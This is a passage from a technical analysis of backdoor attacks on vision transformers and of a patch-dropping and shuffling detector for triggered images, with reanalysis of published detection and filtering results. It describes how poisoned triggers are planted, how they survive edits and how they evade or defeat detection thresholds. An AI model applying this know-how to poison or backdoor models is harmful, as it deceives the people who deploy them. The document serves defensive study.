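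Newer data support that last possibility. Liu and colleagues tested patch dropping and shuffling on backdoored ViT-Base models trained on ten ImageNet classes, repeating each operation 100 times on randomly selected patches or pairs of patches. The table compares their results for five attacks with the same attacks' results on unedited images. BadViT uses a pattern optimised to draw the model's attention, DBIA uses a square 48 pixels wide, and PASTA, their own attack, adds a faint pattern to a single patch.

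| Attack | Trigger | Clean accuracy: unedited | Dropped | Shuffled | ASR: unedited | Dropped | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | one patch, replaced | 89.0 | 71.4 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 58.2 | 55.8 |
| BadViT | one patch, optimised | 96.0 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 100.0 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| PASTA | one patch, faint | 96.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 98.7 | 38.2 | 43.0 |
| DBIA | nine patches | 95.4 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
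| WaNet | slight warp of the whole image | 92.8 | 71.0 | 61.2 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 83.2 |

The BadNets, BadViT and PASTA triggers each fill exactly one 16-pixel patch. Random dropping stopped 42% of the successful BadNets attacks, 46% of the BadViT attacks and 61% of the PASTA attacks. If the dropped cells line up with the model's patches, each trigger is removed equally often, so the differences must have another cause. PASTA's higher figure is likely due to its faint pattern, which changes the image about twenty times less than the BadNets patch does, as measured by the $l_2$ norm. A faint trigger that only narrowly outweighs the rest of an intact image may fail when other patches are dropped, even if the trigger itself remains.

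The PASTA row also shows that a single faint patch does badly against this kind of editing, even though the attack was developed to evade defences. PASTA gets around this by repeating the pattern in many patches.

### Too many label changes or too few

STRIP flags an image when its prediction is unusually constant. The hit-rate calculation implies the opposite, that a triggered image should change label too often because some of the drops remove its trigger. Both can be right, for different triggers and different edits. A triggered image changes label more often than a clean one if the edit disables the trigger more often than it changes a clean image's label. It changes label less often if the trigger survives edits that change the labels of clean images. When the two rates are similar, label changes don't help distinguish triggered images from clean ones.

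Whether triggers are more or less sensitive than ordinary content to dropped patches depends on how many cells the trigger covers, how many of those it needs to work, and what share of the image the defender removes. The table gives calculated results for a full shuffle and for dropping 6 of 64 cells, on a ViT that handles clean images well when patches are missing but badly when they are shuffled. The calculation assumes that a surviving trigger always determines the prediction.

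| Trigger | Edit | Label changes, triggered image | Label changes, clean image | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | Drop | 9% of trials | rare | too many |
| Four cells, all needed | Drop | 33% of trials | rare | too many |
| Four cells, any one enough | Drop | almost none | rare | weak, too few |
| Whole image | Drop | almost none | rare | weak, too few |
| Whole image | Shuffle | few | many | too few |
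| One cell, works in any position | Shuffle | few | many | too few |
| One cell, works only in its own position | Shuffle | 98% of trials | many | too many, or none |

The last figure is 63/64, the chance that a full shuffle moves a given cell.

Dropping more patches does not simply strengthen the signal, and the same edit can give opposite signals on two sizes of one architecture. With half of the 16-pixel squares blank, at least 8% of clean images change label on the ViT-B that Malik and colleagues tested. A trigger confined to one square disappears in half of the trials, and triggered images still change label more often than clean ones. On ViT-T with half of the 8-pixel squares blank, at least 91% of clean images change label. A one-square trigger still survives half of the trials, and if it determines the label whenever it survives, triggered images change label less often than clean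 ones.

Liu and colleagues' measurements show that triggers can be either less or more stable than clean image content. Dropping patches lowered the BadNets trigger's ASR by 42 points and the model's clean accuracy by 18. With WaNet, dropping lowered clean accuracy by 22 points while the ASR stayed at 92%, and shuffling lowered clean accuracy by 32 points and the ASR by only 9. DBIA's large square is localized, but like a blended trigger it was more stable than clean content, with an ASR of 96.4% under dropping. The square covers nine of the model's 196 patches, under 5% of the image, and if half of all patches were dropped, the chance of losing all nine would be about 1 in 620. The high ASR is what one would expect if a few of the nine patches are enough to activate the backdoor.

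Doan and colleagues choose the method by trigger family, using dropping for localized triggers and shuffling for blended ones. DBIA suggests that the number of patches a trigger can lose and still work is a better guide than its family. Doan and colleagues also report that under dropping, a poisoned model's predictions varied more for triggered images than for clean ones. The hit rate implies this for a small trigger, since some trials remove it and most do not.

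### Moving a trigger to another position

Shuffling keeps a localized trigger in the image but usually moves it, so its effect depends on whether the trigger still works in its new position. Position can matter even in CNNs, although it is commonly thought to matter little there because the same filters pass over the whole image. *TrojViT* (2022), a paper on attacking ViTs, states that backdoor attacks on CNNs are not sensitive to the trigger's position. But in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues showed that moving a 3 by 3 grey-and-black square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50% in two CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. Mirroring each incoming image reduced the success rate to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), a butterfly trained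 into the bottom left corner succeeded on 99.7% of images there and on between 4.1% and 47.8% in three other test groups.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a trigger still works on a ViT when it is moved to a different patch. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on ImageNet with a trigger in one fixed patch, then placed that trigger in each of the 196 patches in turn and averaged the attack success rate (ASR). They tried a random pattern that replaced the patch's pixels and a fainter one added to them. When the training trigger was at the centre of the image, the average ASR was 99.30% for the replaced patch and 79.76% for the added pattern. They call this the trigger radiating effect. For comparison, they trained a CNN with three convolutional and two dense layers on CIFAR-10, using 3 by 3 triggers at the top left or the centre, and tested them at all 900 positions, one pixel apart. The average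 ASR was about 10% in every case, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give.

That comparison changes the architecture, model size, pretraining, dataset, trigger size and spacing of the test positions all at once. An appendix to the same paper reduces these differences by testing a pretrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A 3 by 3 trigger averaged 5.04% and a 9 by 9 trigger 7.52%, and both worked only close to their training position. This agrees with the small CNN's result and answers the objection about dataset and pretraining. However, Liu and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 triggers only in the top left corner, and corners transfer badly in ViTs as well. ResNet-18 is also a dated design. The gap in patch dropping closed once researchers tried ConvNeXt, so ConvNeXt is worth testing here too.

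The effect has limits in the ViT results. A faint pattern trained in the top left patch worked well only in that patch's own row and column, 27 of the 196 positions. This fits Dosovitskiy and colleagues' finding that patches in the same row or column have similar position embeddings, so a trigger that moves along its row receives nearly the same embedding as before. The pattern trained at the centre failed in the four corner patches. Success also depended on the strength of the added pattern. As its $l_2$ norm rose from 0.5 to 4, the average success over all positions rose from 67.01% to 98.89%.

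However, a strong trigger doesn't always transfer. When Liu and colleagues put a BadNets patch through the same test, it averaged about 14% on the two ten-class datasets, 11% on CIFAR-100 and 1.17% on ImageNet, even though it changed the pixels more than the random pattern that had reached 99.30%. This may be because BadNets triggers are usually placed in a corner. A ViT can therefore learn a backdoor that works almost anywhere in the image or one tied to a single position, and the architecture alone does not determine which.

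The faint-pattern results also conflict with a theoretical claim in *SFIBA* (2025), a paper on invisible triggers. It uses the neural tangent kernel, an idealised model of neural network training, to argue that moving an invisible trigger to a place that does not overlap its training position disables the backdoor. The weakest pattern in the ViT test, with a norm of 0.5, changed the image less than the PASTA trigger, which Liu and colleagues present as imperceptible, yet it still succeeded at 67% of positions on average. The argument therefore does not describe this ViT, even if it holds for the idealised model.

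The transfer test also doesn't predict how a trigger will respond to shuffling. BadViT's trigger worked in every position when the rest of the image was intact, yet shuffling cut its ASR to 66%. The scrambled surroundings may have weakened it, or the shuffle may have cut through the trigger itself. DBIA's square trigger averaged an ASR of only 13.5% on the ten ImageNet classes when moved whole to other positions, but kept 99.6% after shuffling. The shuffle exchanged only some pairs of patches, so it probably left several of the trigger's nine patches in place.

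An attacker can also train the model to recognize the trigger in many positions. Li and colleagues proposed doing this by applying random shifts and other transformations to the poisoned training images. *Explainability Matters* (2021), a study of backdoors in chest X-ray classifiers, placed the trigger at random locations during training, and the attack success rate stayed at 96% or higher wherever the trigger appeared. Shuffling an image on the model's own patch grid moves such a trigger without disabling it, so the backdoored image may keep its predicted label more often than a clean one.

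## How does the patch-processing detector decide that an image is triggered?

Doan and colleagues' detector runs the suspect model on many edited copies of each incoming image, half with patches dropped and half with patches shuffled. It flags the image if the label changes too often under dropping or too rarely under shuffling. The defender sets both limits using measurements on clean images.

### What the detector takes from STRIP

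STRIP, the earlier detector by Gao and colleagues, makes $N$ copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean picture. In their example, a handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 receives varying labels. The same 8 with a small square in the corner receives the label 7, the target class, in every blend. They score an image by the average entropy of the model's outputs:

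$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$ for copy $n$. The score is 0 if the model is certain about every copy, and about 3.32 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. The detector marks an image as triggered if its score is low.

The defender has no triggered images to help choose the cut-off, so Gao and colleagues derive it from clean ones. They assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution, estimate its mean and standard deviation, and set the cut-off at the percentile that matches an acceptable FPR. On CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The cut-off for a 1% FPR was 0.28, and STRIP missed none of the triggered images. On handwritten digits with the square as the trigger, the cut-off for a 1% FPR was 0.026, and STRIP missed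 1.85% of the triggered images. These tests used small CNNs, the largest with about 308,000 parameters, so they do not show how STRIP performs on a ViT.

Doan and colleagues also calibrate on clean images, but they edit patches instead of blending images and count label changes instead of computing entropy. Their method therefore needs only the predicted labels, not the full list of class probabilities. STRIP computes the entropy of each copy separately, so a model that confidently gave ten different labels to ten copies would score 0, the same as a model that confidently gave all ten the same label. A count of label changes distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't measure how close each copy came to changing label.

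The choice of edit may also matter for triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues built one that succeeded on 98.20% of images from seven chosen CIFAR-10 classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers when the defender has no triggered examples. Blending in another picture can disturb the object that the trigger depends on, so the label varies as it would for a clean image. Dropping a tenth of the patches usually leaves the object recognisable, so the trigger should keep working until a drop removes the trigger itself, which would change the label. Doan and colleagues did not test this case.

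### The algorithm

Let $F(x)$ be the label the model gives to image $x$. In trial $t$, the defender makes one copy, $x_t^{\text{drop}}$, with a random set of patches dropped, and another, $x_t^{\text{shuf}}$, with all patches in a random order. After $T$ trials of each, the two flip counts are

$$F_d(x) = \#\{t : F(x_t^{\text{drop}}) \neq F(x)\}, \qquad F_s(x) = \#\{t : F(x_t^{\text{shuf}}) \neq F(x)\}.$$

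The symbol $\#$ stands for the number of trials in which the two labels differ. The comparison is with the model's own label for the unedited image, so nobody has to know the correct label.

The defender then proceeds as follows.

1. Before deployment, compute $F_d$ and $F_s$ for a set of clean images, fewer than 1,000 in the experiments of Doan and colleagues.
2. Set the drop threshold $k_d$ to the 90th percentile of the clean drop counts, and the shuffle threshold $k_s$ to the 10th percentile of the clean shuffle counts.
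3. For each incoming image, compute both counts and flag the image if $F_d(x) > k_d$ or $F_s(x) < k_s$.

The "or" lets the defender run the detector without knowing the trigger's family, since each test covers the family that the other handles poorly.

The grid for these edits need not match the model's own patches. For dropping, Doan and colleagues divide the image into an 8 by 8 grid and report that removing about 10% of the cells, or 6 of 64, gave consistently higher TPRs and true negative rates across datasets. For shuffling, detection on ViTs was consistently effective when the pieces were about the size of the model's patches. This fits how position embeddings work, since such a shuffle moves patches without cutting through them. The main text gives no value for $T$, so the examples below use $T = 20$, the value Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used when they reran the dropping test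 in *DF-LoGiT*.

### One clean image and one triggered image

Suppose a defender calibrates on 500 clean images with $T = 20$ and obtains $k_d = 2$ and $k_s = 6$. This means at least 90% of the clean images changed label in at most 2 of 20 drops, and at least 90% changed label in 6 or more of 20 shuffles. The counts in this example are invented.

| Incoming image | Label of the unedited image | $F_d$ (flag if above 2) | $F_s$ (flag if below 6) | Decision |
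|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no trigger | cat | 1 | 14 | clean |
| Cat with a coloured square | truck | 7 | 11 | triggered |

For the clean cat image, one drop happened to remove the face, and the model classified the image as "dog". Shuffling broke up the animal in most trials, as it does for most clean images. Both counts are within the normal range, so the detector treats the image as clean.

The model labels the second picture "truck" because of the square. In seven trials, dropping patches damaged the square and changed the label to "cat". Seven exceeds the threshold of 2, so the detector flags the image, although its shuffle count looks ordinary. If the trigger were a faint reflection instead, the drop count might be 0 and the shuffle count 1. The drop count would be normal, but the shuffle count would be below its threshold of 6, so the detector would still flag the image.

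Each decision takes $2T + 1$ forward passes (complete runs of the model), one to label the unedited image and one to label each copy. With $T = 20$, that is 41 passes per image, and calibrating on 1,000 clean images takes 41,000 passes for each checkpoint. The copies are independent, so a processor with spare capacity can run them as one batch. Gao and colleagues measured 6.1 milliseconds for STRIP with ten copies, against 4.6 milliseconds for the model's ordinary prediction. Batching helps less in a busy service, where processors have little spare capacity.

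Gao and colleagues also propose choosing the number of copies, $N$, from clean images alone, by increasing it until the spread of the clean scores stops changing much. A defender could choose $T$ in the same way.

### Reported detection rates

Doan and colleagues tested the detector on ViT, DeiT and three CNNs. For the BadNets square on ViT, they report a TPR of 90.08% and a true negative rate of 99.48% on CIFAR-10, and 95.80% and 64.75% on TinyImageNet. Each cell in the table gives the TPR and then the FPR, in per cent, with the FPR calculated from their true negative rate.

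| BadNets square | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.08 / 0.52 | 91.88 / 3.82 | 88.12 / 37.12 | 88.80 / 10.67 | 90.00 / 12.28 |
| GTSRB | 94.89 / 1.22 | 93.62 / 2.34 | 20.15 / 19.30 | 93.80 / 10.01 | 93.89 / 7.09 |
| TinyImageNet | 95.80 / 35.25 | 95.80 / 35.27 | 81.30 / 79.49 | 99.00 / 43.52 | 98.60 / 57.36 |

Apart from VGG11, the models differ little in how many triggered images the detector catches, but it raises fewer false alarms on the transformers. A true positive rate means little by itself. For example, with VGG11 on TinyImageNet, the detector flags 81% of triggered images but also 79% of clean ones, so it barely distinguishes them.

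The results for the ReFool reflection depend more on the dataset.

| ReFool reflection | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.00 / 16.80 | 66.80 / 18.50 | 18.00 / 17.20 | 48.90 / 10.70 | 79.10 / 33.10 |
| GTSRB | 84.10 / 4.40 | 83.60 / 6.40 | 80.00 / 1.50 | 80.20 / 3.40 | 83.30 / 7.90 |
| TinyImageNet | 90.90 / 12.30 | 85.30 / 15.00 | 69.90 / 2.90 | 12.00 / 4.00 | 5.10 / 1.10 |

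On TinyImageNet, the detector detects 91% of the images with the reflection trigger on ViT, but only 12% on ResNet18 and 5% on BiT. On GTSRB, the five models are within about four points of each other, and VGG11 and ResNet18 have lower false positive rates than either transformer. Doan and colleagues conclude that the detector is consistently more effective on ViTs. The other two datasets mostly support this, but the reflection results on GTSRB don't.

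In Doan and colleagues' BadNets results, the detector wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images in three of the six transformer results. Its false positive rate (FPR) on TinyImageNet is about 35% for both transformers, and on CIFAR-10 it is 3.82% for DeiT. For BiT, a CNN, the FPR is 7.09% on GTSRB. These figures contradict both parts of their summary, that the FPR is less than 3% on ViTs and more than 10% on CNNs.

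If 100 of every 100,000 incoming images carry the square trigger, the CIFAR-10 rates for ViT give about 90 correct alarms and 520 false ones, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. The TinyImageNet rates give about 96 correct alarms and 35,200 false ones, so about one in 370 is real.

### More false alarms than the rule allows

The two thresholds limit how many clean images the detector can flag. At most 10% of the calibration images can lie strictly above the 90th percentile, and at most 10% strictly below the 10th. The detector flags images in either group, so it can flag up to 20% of the calibration images.

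The two tests probably flag few of the same clean images. An image with an unusually high drop count is fragile, so it will usually change label under shuffling too, whereas an image with an unusually low shuffle count is robust. If the tests were independent, they would together flag 19% of clean images. Because they flag opposite kinds of image, the share should be closer to 20%.

Ties between counts can push the share of clean images flagged far below the maximum. If 97% of clean images never change label when patches are dropped, the 90th percentile is 0 and the drop test flags only the remaining 3%. This could explain how ViT reached an FPR of 0.52% on CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues got a threshold of 6 from their clean images, and the drop test alone flagged 9.04% of them. When Liu and colleagues applied the complete rule to several attacks on four datasets, it flagged 9.79% of clean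 images on average. That is about half of the possible maximum, which suggests that many counts were tied or that one of the two tests flagged few images the other missed.

This limit also applies to a model without a backdoor. The percentile rule can flag as many as 20% of inputs to such a model, so an alarm is weak evidence that a checkpoint contains a backdoor. Doan and colleagues write that the rule would flag only a very small fraction of these inputs, but that is true only when many counts are tied. A defender who wants to flag at most 10% of them in total can use the 95th and 5th percentiles instead, but will then miss more triggered images.

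The 20% limit makes the TinyImageNet results hard to explain. An FPR of 35.25% is far above it, as are the rates for VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT on the same dataset. In total, 7 of the 30 reported rates exceed the limit, 6 of them with the BadNets square. The limit holds exactly only for the calibration images, but with several hundred of them, chance would shift the rate on new clean images by only a few points. Either the calibration images differed systematically from the test images, or the experiments used different thresholds from the ones described.

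A drop threshold fixed at 0 would fit the BadNets figures. An image would then count as triggered if its label changed in even one drop. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where dropping patches barely lowers ViT's clean accuracy, few clean images would change label. On TinyImageNet, whose 200 classes make borderline predictions more common, a third of them might. Doan and colleagues use a drop threshold of 0 in their retraining experiment but don't say whether they used it here, so anyone rerunning the detector should check which thresholds reproduce these numbers.

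### How clean images hide a small trigger

To lower the false alarms on TinyImageNet, the defender must raise $k_d$, which also makes the drop test miss more triggered images. How many more depends on the trigger's size. The table gives the calculated chance that the drop test flags a triggered image, assuming again that the defender drops 6 of 64 cells in each of 20 trials and that only damage to the trigger changes the image's label.

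| Drop threshold $k_d$ | Trigger inside one cell | Trigger across four cells, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 29% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 52% |

The drop test removes a trigger inside a single cell in only 9.4% of the drops, or about 2 of 20. If the clean images are unstable enough to raise the threshold to 6, as in the rerun by Shen and colleagues, the test will almost never flag such a trigger. A threshold of 6 out of 20 means that clean images at the 90th percentile change label in 30% of the drops. Increasing the number of trials $T$ does not solve this, because it would only give more precise estimates of the two rates, and the rate for the trigger would still be lower.

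Dropping more cells in each trial raises the first figure, but it also makes more clean images change label. Faint triggers and large squares deviate from this calculation in opposite directions, but it still shows that the drop test depends on clean images rarely changing label, which is what the threshold measures. A defender who gets a high $k_d$ from calibration knows that the test will miss small triggers on that model.

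### When the shuffle test cannot fire

The shuffle test has a related problem. If at least 10% of the clean images keep their label in every shuffle, the 10th percentile is 0. The test flags only images with counts strictly below that threshold, and a count cannot be negative, so it flags nothing. An image whose reflection survives every shuffle has a count of 0, the most suspicious value possible, but is still not flagged. This leaves only the drop test, which handles blended triggers poorly, so most of them would pass.

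How easily the threshold $k_s$ ends up at 0 depends on how label changes are distributed over the images. ViT-B had 55.5% accuracy after the 64-piece shuffle of Malik and colleagues. If every clean image had the same 55.5% chance of keeping its label in each shuffle, the chance of keeping it 20 times in a row would be less than 1 in 100,000, and $k_s$ would be well above 0. But some images may keep their label in nearly every shuffle, while others almost never do. In the extreme case, over half of the images would always keep their label and have a count of 0. A threshold of 0 is even more likely on Swin-B, which kept 80.1% accuracy after the same shuffle.

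The threshold can also be zero if the model tends to give one label, such as "frog", to images it can no longer recognise. Clean frog images then keep their label however thoroughly the defender scrambles them. In a ten-class dataset with equal classes, frogs make up 10% of the clean images, which is enough to put the 10th percentile at 0. Counting the labels of shuffled clean images would show whether a model has this tendency.

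Changing the rule to "at or below" would let the test flag images again, but it would also flag all clean images with a count of 0, which is at least 10% of clean images. A better remedy is to shuffle more severely, for example with smaller pieces, until few clean images keep their label every time. The defender can check this during calibration without any triggered images.

### Filtering poisoned training data

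Doan and colleagues also use the detector when the defender trains the model on data from an untrusted source. The defender then has no images known to be clean, so cannot use percentiles. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time it has learned both the task and any backdoor. The defender then runs the detector on the training images with that model, removes the flagged ones, and trains again on the rest.

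The table gives the results for a localized trigger. The change in clean accuracy is relative to the same model trained on the unfiltered data.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Relative change (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 98.94 | +0.01 | 10.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT | 98.74 | −0.08 | 9.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 92.30 | −4.53 | 15.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT | 97.10 | −1.43 | 10.39 |
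| GTSRB | ViT | 98.38 | −0.31 | 0.48 |
| GTSRB | DeiT | 97.98 | −0.58 | 0.47 |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 96.58 | −2.31 | 0.46 |
| GTSRB | BiT | 96.89 | −1.85 | 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet | ViT | 85.57 | −1.03 | 0.51 |
| TinyImageNet | DeiT | 88.77 | +1.15 | 0.50 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.79 | −5.65 | 0.55 |
| TinyImageNet | BiT | 72.34 | −10.6 | 0.52 |

Filtering removed the backdoor almost completely from both transformers and reduced their clean accuracy only slightly. The CNNs lost more clean accuracy, which Doan and colleagues attribute to false alarms that remove clean images along with the poisoned ones. The results for BiT on TinyImageNet fit that explanation: its accuracy fell by 8.65 percentage points, and the detector had wrongly flagged 57% of its clean images in the detection test. If the filter made errors at a similar rate, it removed more than half of BiT's clean training data.

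The transformers' ASRs of 10.01% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on TinyImageNet may simply come from including images of the target class in the triggered test sets. These make up one tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images and one in 200 of TinyImageNet's. Doan and colleagues compare such ASRs to random guessing, but a classifier with 98.94% clean accuracy isn't guessing, and it should assign almost no cats or ships to "truck" once the backdoor is gone. If the target-class images do explain the ASRs, the transformers have no measurable backdoor left, while ResNet18's 15.77% on CIFAR-10 means that the trigger still works on a few per cent of the other images.

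The same explanation would apply to the detection results. A truck with the square on it is still labelled a truck after a drop removes the square, so the drop test has no label change to detect. If one in ten triggered CIFAR-10 images is like this, the TPR can hardly exceed 90%. The rates for ViT and BiT are 90.08% and 90.00%. The detector may therefore have caught nearly every CIFAR-10 image on which the trigger changed the label, in which case the published TPR understates how well it detects them.

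For filtering, Doan and colleagues set $k_d = 0$ and $k_s = T$. The drop threshold makes sense as a strict setting, because it removes any image whose label changes under dropping. The shuffle threshold does not make sense with the rule as written, which flags an image if $F_s(x) < T$, that is, if the image keeps its label in even one of the $T$ shuffles. If a clean image has only a 10% chance of keeping its label in each shuffle, it has a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, chance of keeping it at least once in 20 trials. For most clean images, the chance per shuffle is much higher than 10%. The filter would delete nearly the whole training set, and the remaining images could not train a ViT to 98.94% accuracy.

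The experiment must therefore have worked differently. If the rule were "above $k_s$" instead of "below $k_s$", a threshold of $T$ would disable the shuffle test, since no count can exceed $T$. That would be reasonable for an experiment with a localized trigger and would fit the results. The version in the 2023 AAAI proceedings still has $k_s = T$ and puts the VGG11 retraining results in a supplement. It also has smaller errors, such as a step that names "PatchTranslate" where the rest of the method uses PatchShuffle, so an error in the printed threshold is plausible.

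If the shuffle test was off, the retraining results support only the drop test. The paper's retraining table covers only a localized trigger, so it doesn't show whether the same filter would clean a training set poisoned with reflections or warped images. Filtering such a set would require a shuffle threshold between 0 and $T$, and a defender without clean images couldn't use a percentile to set it.

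## Do independent tests reproduce the detector's results?

Four later papers test the patch-processing detector on attacks not designed to evade it. Their results range from catching no triggered images to catching all of them, and none matches the best original results, which combined a TPR above 90% with an FPR near 1%. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues ran only the drop test in *You Are Catching My Attention*, the 2023 paper that introduced the BadViT attack. Liu and colleagues ran the full detector for the PASTA paper, and the same six researchers, Huang and colleagues, ran it for both BackdoorIDS and DetectViT. All four papers present a new attack or a competing detector, so the researchers had a reason to prefer a weak result and little reason to tune the older method.

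The table gives rates in per cent and leaves out PASTA's own attack. It includes some attacks not mentioned earlier. TrojViT places several optimised patches where the model attends most. BadEncoder, DRUPE and BadCLIP poison pretrained encoders, and BadVision is Liu and Zhang's attack on the encoder of LLaVA-1.5. Label-Consistent poisons training images without changing their labels, and Low-Frequency places its trigger in the image's frequency domain. BAVT here refers to an attack, though a defence has the same name.

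| Tested by | Attack | Model | Dataset | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | BadNets | ViT-Base | ImageNet subset; ImageNet; CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 0.60; 0.00; 3.40; 0.08 | 9.60; 9.40; 10.40; 9.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | TrojViT | ViT-Base | same four | 0.20; 3.80; 0.00; 49.41 | 11.20; 9.80; 8.00; 16.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | BadViT | ViT-Base | same four | 35.40; 0.00; 0.54; 0.00 | 11.00; 9.80; 8.80; 10.00 |
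| Liu and colleagues | DBIA | ViT-Base | same four | 0.00; 0.00; 0.00; 0.00 | 10.60; 9.00; 8.60; 10.00 |
| Liu and colleagues | BAVT | ViT-Base | same four | 29.03; 15.33; 22.80; 7.20 | 9.60; 9.40; 8.60; 11.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | WaNet | ViT-Base | same four | 4.40; 0.60; 0.20; 0.20 | 9.60; 10.60; 7.40; 10.80 |
| Yuan and colleagues | BadViT | DeiT | ImageNet | 14.97 | 17.43 |
| Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS | BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | SVHN | 84.32 | 22.73 |
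| Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS | DRUPE | ResNet-34 | GTSRB | 74.66 | 25.13 |
| Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS | BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 63.11 | 31.84 |
| Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS | BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 82.97 | 26.78 |
| Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS | BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO captions | 41.00 | 27.54 |
| Huang and colleagues, DetectViT | BadViT | DeiT-T | Caltech-101 | 90.61 | 18.42 |
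| Huang and colleagues, DetectViT | TrojViT | DeiT-S | TinyImageNet | 87.60 | 21.44 |
| Huang and colleagues, DetectViT | BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 86.97 | 26.78 |
| Huang and colleagues, DetectViT | BadEncoder | ViT-T | GTSRB | 85.44 | 21.58 |
| Huang and colleagues, DetectViT | DRUPE | ViT-T | GTSRB | 75.95 | 23.68 |
| Huang and colleagues, DetectViT | Low-Frequency | ViT-S | TinyImageNet | 100.00 | 17.05 |
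| Huang and colleagues, DetectViT | Label-Consistent | ViT-S | TinyImageNet | 0.00 | 20.21 |
| Huang and colleagues, DetectViT | Optimised blended trigger | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 88.20 | 20.86 |

### Chance-level detection in the PASTA tests

Liu and colleagues applied both tests with the published percentiles. They report an average true positive rate of 10.34% and an average "false negative rate" of 9.79%, but they define the second figure as the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags, which is the false positive rate. Because the two rates are so close, an alarm is almost no evidence that an image contains a trigger.

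Liu and colleagues' averages include several versions of their own attack. For the six earlier attacks alone, the TPR averages 7.2% and the FPR 9.95%. In 19 of these 24 tests, the detector flagged triggered images less often than clean ones. The results differ most from the original on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, where Liu and colleagues found a TPR of 3.40% at an FPR of 10.40%, while Doan and colleagues had reported 90.08% at 0.52%.

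The DBIA results suggest that the shuffle test never flagged an input. On the ImageNet subset, DBIA kept an ASR of 99.6% under shuffling while clean accuracy fell to 69.2%, so its triggered images should have had suspiciously low shuffle counts. Yet the detector flagged none of them. A shuffle threshold of 0, which disables the test, would explain both this and why the FPR stayed near 10%, the share of clean images that the drop test alone should flag. If Liu and colleagues exchanged only some pairs of patches, as in their robustness tests, enough clean images may have kept their label through every shuffle to lower the threshold to 0.

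If so, the near-zero TPRs on DBIA and WaNet were measured with half of the detector disabled by calibration, so a working shuffle test might still catch these triggers.

The drop test ran, but it caught only 0.6% of BadNets-triggered images on the ImageNet subset. In the separate robustness test, random drops stopped 42% of the successful BadNets attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 18 points, so triggered images probably changed label more often than clean ones on average. But a minority of clean images whose labels change easily can push the drop threshold above the number of label changes for a typical triggered image. The other attacks on this dataset fit that explanation. Drops stopped 26% of the successful TrojViT attacks and the detector caught 0.2% of them, while drops stopped 46% of the BadViT attacks and the detector caught 35.4%. If the detector used the same edits as the robustness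 test, these figures would fit a threshold of slightly under half the trials.

### The drop test in the BadViT paper

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the drop test on 1,000 clean ImageNet images, then ran it on 500 clean and 500 triggered ones. They varied the share of patches dropped and the number of trials. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered images flagged, then the percentage of clean images flagged.

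| Patches dropped | 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.86 / 70.74 | 98.40 / 98.00 | 99.60 / 99.60 |
| 2% | 49.10 / 47.90 | 85.23 / 86.17 | 89.62 / 88.58 |
| 5% | 22.95 / 25.85 | 37.52 / 40.28 | 35.93 / 38.08 |
| 10% | 12.78 / 15.03 | 12.38 / 17.23 | 14.97 / 17.43 |

The paper labels the second number in each pair the true negative rate, but its text treats the number as the share of clean images wrongly flagged. The table above does the same. If the label were correct, the drop test would be almost perfect at 1% with 100 trials and far worse than chance at 10%. The text's reading is more plausible, because the two numbers differ by less than 5 points in all twelve settings, as they would for a detector that ignores the trigger. The confusion may come from Doan and colleagues, who define the true negative rate correctly in their text but as the misdetection of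 clean samples in a figure caption.

These results are weak evidence about the original detector because Yuan and colleagues probably used a different rule. A threshold at the 90th percentile of clean counts would flag about 10% of clean images at every setting, never 99.6%. The share flagged also falls as more patches are dropped, although dropping more patches should cause more label changes. Yuan and colleagues may have flagged images whose labels changed too rarely, as STRIP does. Still, the similar rates at the intermediate settings suggest that clean and BadViT images had similar label-change counts on that model.

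### Higher detection rates with more false alarms

The detector works moderately well in the BackdoorIDS and DetectViT papers. It catches 74% to 100% of triggered images in ten of the 13 tests, with false positive rates of 17% to 27% in those ten. The DetectViT paper also reports an AUC of 0.78 to 0.89 for seven of its eight attacks. For the eighth, Label-Consistent, the AUC is 0.47 and the detector catches no triggered images.

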